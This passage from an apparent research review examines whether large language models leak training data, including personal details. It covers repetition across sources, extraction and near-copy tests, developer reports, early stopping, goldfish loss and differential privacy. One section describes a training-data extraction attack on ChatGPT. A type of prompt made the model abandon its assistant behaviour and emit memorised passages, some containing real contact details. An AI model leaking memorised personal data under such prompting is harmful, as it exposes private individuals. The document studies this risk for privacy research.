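*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that privacy research concentrates too much on memorisation, makes the stronger claim that research has shown word-for-word recall not to be a significant risk for text with fewer than four copies. Such recall does look rare on the evidence from models of up to about 7 billion parameters. But the controlled tests covered few passages and no very large models, so they don't rule out that a model could repeat a medical history that appears on a single page.

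## Do large recent models trained for few epochs still leak?

The experiments that inserted texts into training data used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and many models in everyday use are much larger. Researchers have extracted long passages from several of these larger models, so large models trained for few epochs do leak. It is harder to find out how many times a model had trained on the passages it leaked. A developer's figure for the number of epochs doesn't show this, because it is an average over the training data.

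### Epochs vary by source

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens from a collection of 499 billion, or about 0.6 epochs. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains that OpenAI sampled the sources it considered better more often, accepting a little overfitting in exchange for better training data. GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times, but on fewer than half of the pages taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

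Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) published similar figures for Soofi S, a 32-billion-parameter model, in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. They trained it on about 27 trillion tokens, first on varied text and then, for a shorter phase, on the best text.

| Kind of text | Passes, GPT-3 | Planned passes, Soofi S (first phase) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 0.44 | 0 to 1 |
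| Web pages selected for quality | 2.9 | 3 |
| English Wikipedia | 3.4 | 5 |
| Two collections of books | 0.43 and 1.9 | – |
| English PDF documents | – | 1 |
| German newspapers and trade press | – | 2 |
| Top tenth of German web pages | – | 8.4 |

Droste and colleagues planned two more passes over English Wikipedia in the second phase. They used only about 20 of the 23 trillion tokens they had prepared for the first phase, so the true figures for that phase are slightly lower.

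Even these figures leave out some repetition, because Soofi S also trained on machine-written rewordings of high-quality web pages. In the Hubble experiments, models memorised personal details from reworded copies, so a count of three passes over a page may understate the risk to anyone the page mentions.

The number of passes can also vary within a source. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the open model's developers repeated higher-quality documents more often than others of the same kind. The developers of K2-V2, another open model, decided how often to repeat a web document partly by how many copies they found. *K2-V2* (2025) reports a weight of 3 for documents with 2 to 5 copies and a weight of 10 for those with more than 1,000. This greatly reduces the repetition of popular text, but the model still trains on it more often than on text that appeared once.

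Few developers publish such figures. Droste and colleagues note that most releases give little more than a total token count. OpenAI published the number of passes over the training data for GPT-3, but in 2023 it gave no details of how it had assembled the data for GPT-4. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often such a model was trained on a particular text, even if they can count copies of that text on the web.

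### Extraction from open models and ChatGPT

Nasr and colleagues also ran the automated search they had used on GPT-2 on newer open models and on ChatGPT.

Extracting training text from ChatGPT was harder because OpenAI had trained it to answer like an assistant, so it seldom continued web pages. The team found a type of prompt that made the 2023 version stop responding conversationally and output training text about 150 times as often as usual. With about $200 worth of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 different training passages, some containing real people's contact details.

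The number of strings found depends on how much text the researchers generate, so Nasr and colleagues also estimated how many remained. They used a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see:

P(next memorised string is new) ≈ strings found exactly once / all memorised strings generated, counting repeats

Suppose a model outputs 10,000 memorised strings, and 6,000 of them appear only once. The next memorised string then has about a 60% chance of being new, so a longer search would find many more. If only 100 had appeared once, the search would be nearly complete, at least for that kind of prompt.

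The legal paper *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) quotes an estimate by Nasr and colleagues that verbatim training data took up about 10% of a model's capacity, whereas the 604 texts in the original GPT-2 study would have taken up roughly 0.01%. The legal paper also cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. The range is wide partly because these are averages from different models, datasets and extraction methods.

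Nasr and colleagues did not have ChatGPT's training data, so they could not count how often it had trained on each passage. Their results show that a large commercial model leaked training data, but not whether it had memorised any passage after training on it only once.

### Famous and obscure books

Researchers can measure how much of a particular book a model has memorised by testing it passage by passage, rather than searching whatever text the model happens to produce. As in Hayes and colleagues' extraction test, they give the model 50 tokens and calculate the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. That probability reaches 50% only if the correct tokens have an average probability of about 0.986, so very little of an unfamiliar novel should reach that level.

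In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) used this measure to test more than a dozen models on books from Books3, a collection of pirated ebooks that Meta used to train its Llama models. Most of the models had memorised little of most books, but an average over many books would not show how much the results varied between them. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, had at least an even chance of reproducing passages that covered 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey.

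### Near-copies that exact tests miss

A model can also reproduce a passage with a comma missing, and most tests would count that as a failed extraction. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured how much extraction these tests miss.

In one example, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model was given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. When the model chose the most likely token each time, its continuation differed slightly from the book, so the usual test found no memorisation. Yet the exact text had a probability of 0.14, so random sampling would produce it about once in seven attempts. The exact text and close variants had a combined probability of at least 0.72.

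Adding up the probabilities of all the variants directly is impractical, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore kept only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then added the probabilities of the finished continuations within five token edits of the original. The total is a lower bound, because the search may discard some close variants.

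They applied four tests to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

| Test | Passages extracted |
|---|---|
| Exact copy, choosing the most likely token each time | 0.61% |
| Near-copy, choosing the most likely token each time | 1.62% |
| Exact copy with a probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% |
| Near-copies with a combined probability of at least 0.1% | 2.57% |

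The usual test, in the first row, found less than a quarter as many passages as the test in the last row. On 5,000 passages written after the model's training data ended, the rates stayed close to zero, so correct guesses at unseen text can't explain much of the difference.

The tests for exact copies missed more in larger models. Cooper and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*. The number of extractable passages rose from 240 at 7 billion parameters to 4,324 at 70 billion, or roughly 39% of those in the book. The test counted 1,606 of the 4,324 only because it accepted near-copies, which typically differed from the original by as little as a space beside a dash. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on several editions, in which case it had also trained on the novel more than once.

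### Other text in the prompt

Extraction tests usually give a model only the start of a training passage. In practice, prompts often include other text, such as documents from a search tool. These documents might reduce leakage, because the model can draw on them instead of memorised text.

Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For 50,000 random web passages, they calculated the probability of each continuation with no other text, after a related document and after an unrelated one.

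Adding a document moved more passages below the extraction threshold than above it, so overall leakage fell. But many passages stayed above the threshold in all three conditions, especially when the model received 128 tokens of the original instead of 32. Most of the passages that crossed the threshold were already close to it. Some became extractable only with an added document, so a test without documents would have missed them.

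However, Satvaty and colleagues used a very low threshold, counting a 32-token continuation as extractable if its probability was above e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million. A predictable passage could meet it without the model having memorised the passage, and few attackers would make nine million attempts at one passage. The stable group matters more for privacy, but only its passages with much higher probabilities are a practical risk.

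### What developers report

Google has published extraction tests of Gemma, its family of open models. *VaultGemma* (2025) counts a continuation as an exact copy if every token matches the training text, and as an approximate copy if it is within an edit distance of 10%. The tests detected memorisation in every ordinary version of Gemma.

Memorisation rates have fallen over time. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that its models memorise long passages at a much lower rate than earlier models, with little difference between the 4, 12 and 27 billion parameter versions. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports a similar fall in Google's main commercial models. *VaultGemma* attributes the decline in Gemma to changes in the models' design and training. Google changed several things at once, so the trend doesn't show whether fewer repetitions were responsible.

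Counting exact copies also misses more memorisation than it used to. In Gemma 3, approximate copying increased about 24-fold on average relative to exact copying, so reporting only exact copies would make the model look much safer than it is.

Google found no personal information in the memorised outputs of Gemma 3 or Gemini 2.5. Its detection software flags text broadly, so it is more likely to raise false alarms than to miss an obvious phone number. This is reassuring about the average training text, but how reassuring depends on how many copies the software examined. Suppose a model copies 100 of 100,000 tested passages, and none of those copies contains personal information. The true share of memorised passages that contain it could still be as high as about 3%, which would be 300,000 out of 10 million.

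### Personal data and books

Most of the detailed evidence about large recent models concerns books and Wikipedia. The evidence on personal data is much more limited and consists mainly of the contact details that Nasr and colleagues extracted from ChatGPT, Google's failure to find any in its tests, and experiments on smaller or older models.

Results for books don't transfer easily to personal data. A chapter with one word changed is still a copy, but changing one digit of a phone number produces a different number, which may belong to someone else. A test that allows five edits in 50 tokens could therefore count a wrong number as a leak. A 50-token test can also miss a real leak, such as a person's correct name and number in an otherwise new sentence. Google's software would not examine that output either, because it checks only outputs that count as copies.

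An attacker's starting information matters more for personal data too. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes three cases:

- **Verbatim:** the attacker has the training text that comes immediately before the detail.
- **Associative:** the attacker knows something about the person, such as their name.
- **Extractable:** the attacker makes a general request, such as asking for a list of phone numbers.

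The tests on books correspond to the first case. Someone who owns the book can easily supply the previous 50 tokens, but a stranger looking for a home address usually doesn't have the rest of the page it appeared on. In the Hubble experiments, attackers who knew only a name did much worse than those who had most of a biography.

Personal details are probably also repeated less often than famous books. If someone's address appears on only one ordinary web page, GPT-3 had less than an even chance of training on it, and Soofi S would have trained on it at most once. But Soofi S also trained on a collection of 193 million German newspaper articles, with two passes planned, and newspapers often name private individuals. Contact details in an email signature may also occur dozens of times in one long exchange, like the links that GPT-2 memorised.

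### Do these results support hypothesis B?

Models trained for only one or two passes over trillions of tokens still leak, though they probably have a small generalisation gap. This supports the view that leakage can occur without much overfitting. However, outsiders can rarely measure the gap, because they need comparable text that the developer left out of training.

The results give little support to the stronger claim that a model usually memorises a text after seeing it once. Harry Potter and *Sandman Slim* were both in Books3, so Llama 3.1 could have memorised either. If one copy were usually enough, it should have reproduced much more of *Sandman Slim*. The obvious difference is that the web contains many other copies of Harry Potter and long quotations from it. This favours hypothesis C, although nobody counted the copies and the two novels differ in other ways.

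In a novel of 100,000 tokens, the 0.13% amounts to only 130 tokens, or fewer than three passages of 50 tokens. These could be lines that readers have quoted online, or stock phrases that a good model can guess.

OLMo 2 offers a better test because its training data is public. Researchers could search the data for exact and near copies of the Wikipedia passages the model reproduces, and work out how many times it was trained on each. Any long passage it reproduces after training on it only once would be strong evidence for the stronger form of hypothesis B.

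## Does preventing overfitting prevent leakage?

If overfitting causes leakage, a remedy for overfitting should also stop the leakage. The usual remedies are early stopping, which ends training before validation loss rises, and regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. *The Secret Sharer* found that weight decay and dropout did little to stop small models memorising canaries. Early stopping would not have helped with GPT-2, because its loss on unseen text was still falling when training ended. Fine-tuning is a better test, because developers train for several epochs on a small dataset and validation loss often starts to rise.

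### Stopping early

In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned eight open models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each for up to eight epochs on at most 5,000 examples from public datasets, such as news summaries and question-answering tasks. After each epoch, they gave the model 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training example and counted the example as memorised if the model produced the next 20 tokens exactly.

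Memorisation rose sharply in the first few epochs, often well before validation perplexity reached its minimum. Hypothesis A implies that training should stop at this minimum, but doing so left substantially more memorised text than stopping when the model performed best on its task.

A third rule worked better than either. It measures what share of the four-, five- and six-token phrases in the real continuation also occur in the model's output, and stops training when the average passes 20%. Examples that a model was about to memorise usually scored higher than others, so the measure gives some warning. The researchers also tried two changes to the loss. The table shows averages over six of the models.

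| Remedy | Examples memorised | Shortfall from best task performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | – |
| Stopping when phrase overlap passes 20% | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| Penalty for excessive confidence in phrases | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Leaving random tokens out of the loss | 6.1% | 5.2% |

Early stopping can therefore reduce leakage, but it worked best when the researchers monitored memorisation instead of validation loss. Even then, the models memorised 8% of examples and did worse at their tasks. Some of the memorised text was probably repeated wording, since Slack and Al Moubayed found the highest memorisation rates in templated material such as medical text and questions. Hypothesis C could therefore explain much of the early memorisation.

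In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) got a result closer to what hypothesis A predicts. They had GPT-4o write news articles, blog posts and other documents about invented events, then fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on batches that were about 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. They tested memorisation by checking whether a model could produce the last 50 tokens of a document exactly. The models could almost never do this before fine-tuning, or at any stage for documents left out of training, so guessing can't explain the results.

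Loss on the unseen documents fell at first and then rose. The strongest models could recite all the endings only well after this loss began to rise. Stopping training when the loss was lowest would have prevented much of the recitation, though not necessarily all.

But this depended on how much of each batch was fiction. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised the share to 50% or 100%, the models seemed to memorise the documents without first getting better at predicting unseen ones, so there was no safe point to stop training. Slack and Al Moubayed did not mix in other text, which may be why their models memorised so early. They also asked the models to recite only 20 tokens, which is easier than reciting 50.

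### When regularisation increases leakage

Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022) proved in *Parameters or Privacy* that ridge regularisation, an L2 penalty on large parameters, can make membership inference easier. Their proof is for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, when the model has many more parameters than training examples. It assumes the attacker sees the model's prediction for a record but not the true value.

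Without a penalty, such a model fits its training values exactly, including any noise. Its predictions for training records therefore vary as widely as the values do, while its predictions for new records stay closer to zero. An attacker can guess that a record with an extreme prediction was in the training data. The penalty pulls all predictions towards zero but shrinks those for new records by a larger proportion, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

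Suppose the model has ten parameters per training example and uses only a tiny fraction of the features that affect the value. Tan and colleagues' formulas give its predictions 9 times as much variance for training records as for new ones. As the penalty grows, this ratio approaches 11, and the best attacker's advantage rises from 0.48 to about 0.52.

The rise is small, but hypothesis A predicts a large fall. A very strong penalty makes the model predict almost zero for every record, so the generalisation gap (the difference between its average errors on training and new records) almost vanishes.

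The theorem assumes Gaussian data and an attacker who knows exactly how both kinds of prediction are distributed. In practice, rounding could hide differences between predictions that are all close to zero. Tan and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to language tasks, and a language model trained on trillions of tokens has far fewer parameters than training tokens. L2 regularisation did weaken Shokri and colleagues' attack on shopping models, so the effect of regularisation on leakage depends on the setting.

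### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Other remedies limit what a model can learn from a particular text. One is the goldfish loss, which *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) introduced. It leaves some tokens out of the training loss:

goldfish loss = −(1/number of tokens counted) × Σ log p(token t, given the tokens before it), summed over the counted tokens only

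The model still receives the omitted tokens as context but is never trained to predict them. When it later starts to generate the passage, it has to predict each omitted token from general patterns of language, and one wrong prediction means the output is no longer an exact copy.

Suppose a model predicts each memorised token with a probability of 0.999 and each token omitted from training with a probability of 0.95. It recites a 16-token passage correctly 98% of the time if training omits no tokens, but 75% of the time if training omits one token in three. For a 256-token passage, the probability falls from 77% to about 1%.

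Training must leave out the same tokens each time the text appears. If it left out a random quarter each time and the text appeared 12 times, any given token would have about a one in 17 million chance of being left out every time, so the model would train on practically every token. The goldfish loss instead selects which tokens to leave out based on the tokens before them, so exact copies are missing the same tokens. Rewording a passage can change which tokens are left out, so a model might learn the missing tokens from reworded copies. Slack and Al Moubayed left out tokens at random, which may partly explain why their models still memorised some examples.

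Goldfish loss has also reduced copying in larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on books from Project Gutenberg. It gave each model 50 tokens and compared the next 500 with the original using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the text matches in the same order. A perfect copy scores 1. After 128 exposures, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the models trained with goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. Their training left out only 2% of tokens, and they did about as well as ordinary models on standard tests, or better.

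*Democratizing AI* (2025) used a stronger version, which left out half the tokens, to further train models of 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on Wikipedia. Exact recitation fell to about the same level as for articles left out of this training. It rose slightly in the largest model, probably because that model had already memorised some of the omitted tokens in its original training.

These results don't show that goldfish loss protects personal data. If the loss excludes two digits of a ten-digit phone number, the model may still reveal the other eight, and an attacker would then have only 100 numbers to try. Training still lowers the model's loss on the included tokens, so membership inference remains possible.

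### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one unit of the training data can affect the trained model. A unit might be a short sequence, a whole document or everything about one person. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one unit, and S any set of possible trained models. A training method M is differentially private if, for every choice of D, D′ and S:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

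A smaller privacy budget, ε, gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed the limit. Developers usually meet the condition by capping each unit's contribution to an update and adding random noise to the total.

The limit applies to anything an attacker does with the model. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting someone's nine-digit number from a model that never trained on it. If ε is 2 and δ is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, training on one unit that contains the number can raise the chance to at most 7.5 in a billion.

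Differential privacy also limits the generalisation gap. Yeom and colleagues showed that the gap, divided by the maximum loss B, equals the advantage of a simple membership attacker. Differential privacy limits every attacker's advantage, so it limits this one too. Ignoring δ:

gap / B ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

If ε is 0.1 and B is 10, the expected gap is at most 0.5. The limit is much looser at ε = 2, where an attacker could be right up to 88% of the time, though real attacks may be far less accurate.

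But a small generalisation gap does not guarantee any privacy, because the gap is an average, whereas differential privacy has to hold for every unit. Suppose a model always recites the nine-digit number after training on it once. Training has raised the number's probability from one in a billion to one, which no privacy budget below about 20 could allow. If this happens with only one document in a million, the gap hardly changes.

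Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, with differential privacy throughout. *VaultGemma* reports a privacy budget (ε) of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google tested the model on about a million training passages and detected no exact or approximate copies. It did detect memorisation in Gemma 2, which was trained without differential privacy and whose data and older training recipe were used for VaultGemma.

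Google's published settings imply that VaultGemma made roughly four passes over a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, training on about 53 trillion in total. The privacy budget covers all of these passes, so a model can train for several epochs without detectable memorisation if each sequence has little influence on it.

Duplicates weaken the guarantee because the paper counts repeated sequences as separate units. The same document could enter the dataset up to seven times, although most sources contributed each document fewer than three times. By the standard rule, seven copies multiply ε by seven, to 14. This raises the limit on an attacker's chance of getting the nine-digit number from 7.5 in a billion to about 1 in 800. The true risk may be much lower, but a person whose details appear on many pages has a much weaker guarantee than the headline figure suggests.

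Differential privacy also reduced the model's performance. The first three rows of the table give scores from *VaultGemma*. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which measured the share of claims in each model's answers that were factually supported.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
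|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Supported claims about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Supported claims about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

VaultGemma did about as well as the 2019 model GPT-2 on several of these tests. Of the three standard tests, it fell furthest behind Gemma 3 on general knowledge. Feldman's theory would predict this, because a model that can't learn much from any one example will struggle to learn facts that appear only a few times. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so private training may not account for the whole difference.

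### Repeating data without overfitting

Developers are running short of new high-quality text, so many now train on their best data for several epochs. A common rule of thumb is that repeating data up to about four times does little harm to performance. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng et al., 2026) argues that developers can repeat data many more times if they leave enough other training between repetitions.

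They first measured how quickly a 100-million-parameter model forgets. Its advantage on text it had already seen over unseen text peaked after about 0.15 billion further tokens of training and had largely faded after 1 to 5 billion. They then trained similar models repeatedly on 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics, adding different amounts of web text to lengthen each epoch. Accuracy on a mathematics test peaked after about 30 epochs when each epoch was 0.85 billion tokens long, and after about 175 when each was 1.6 billion. The proportion of mathematics in the data also changed, so the longer gap between repetitions may not explain the whole difference.

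If hypothesis A were right, developers could repeat data many times without overfitting or leakage, which would be good for privacy. Hypothesis C suggests the opposite, because over 175 epochs the model trains on every text at least 175 times, and GPT-2 memorised a random string after training on it only about 120 times.

Spacing out repeated texts might reduce leakage by giving a model time to forget each one, but Zuo and colleagues did not test this. They measured memorisation by loss and distinguished it from the ability to recite text. They also expect larger models to forget more slowly, so a schedule that is safe for a small model could be risky for a large one. Until someone tests extraction under such schedules, good performance on unseen data is not evidence that the repeated texts are safe.

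### What regulators say about overfitting

In *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI*, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls overfitting "one possible cause of ML models being vulnerable to privacy attacks", but says that "avoiding overfitting will not completely eliminate the risks".

That agrees well with the evidence. The guidance is less clear about what overfitting is. It describes an overfitted model as "almost remembering particular examples", but a model can do that with a small generalisation gap. The guidance is advice on good practice, not a statutory code, according to the ICO's *About this guidance*.

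The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) published an opinion on when an AI model counts as anonymous. It tells national authorities to consider whether the developer used regularisation "to improve model generalisation and reduce overfitting" and, "crucially", whether the developer used effective privacy techniques such as differential privacy. It adds that neither measure is conclusive. Tan and colleagues showed that regularisation can increase leakage, which supports the EDPB's emphasis on privacy techniques.

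More importantly, the EDPB says the likelihood of obtaining personal data from an anonymous model must be insignificant "for any data subject". Neither a small train-test gap nor a low average rate of memorisation can show that this holds for every person.

Drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI came closest to treating overfitting as the main problem, though for copyright rather than privacy. In the first draft, "signatories are encouraged to avoid an overfitting" of their models, according to *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) by COMMUNIA, an association that campaigned for users' rights during the drafting. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) went further. Under a measure called "Prevent copyright-related overfitting", signatories would make "best efforts to prevent an overfitting of their general-purpose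 AI model", so that systems built on it would not generate infringing copies. Larger companies would also have to document their efforts to avoid overfitting.

In the usual sense of overfitting, a developer could have met that commitment with a model like GPT-2, which reproduced hundreds of training passages.

The third draft replaced overfitting with memorisation. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* quotes a commitment to reduce "the risk that a model memorizes copyrighted training content" to the point of repeatedly producing infringing outputs. According to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters then dropped this wording too because memorisation has no legal definition. In the final version, signatories commit to safeguards that "prevent their models from generating outputs that reproduce training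 content" in an infringing way. A developer can test for such outputs directly, whatever the model's generalisation gap. But this commitment covers only outputs, so a developer could comply by filtering the outputs of a model that still has the text memorised.
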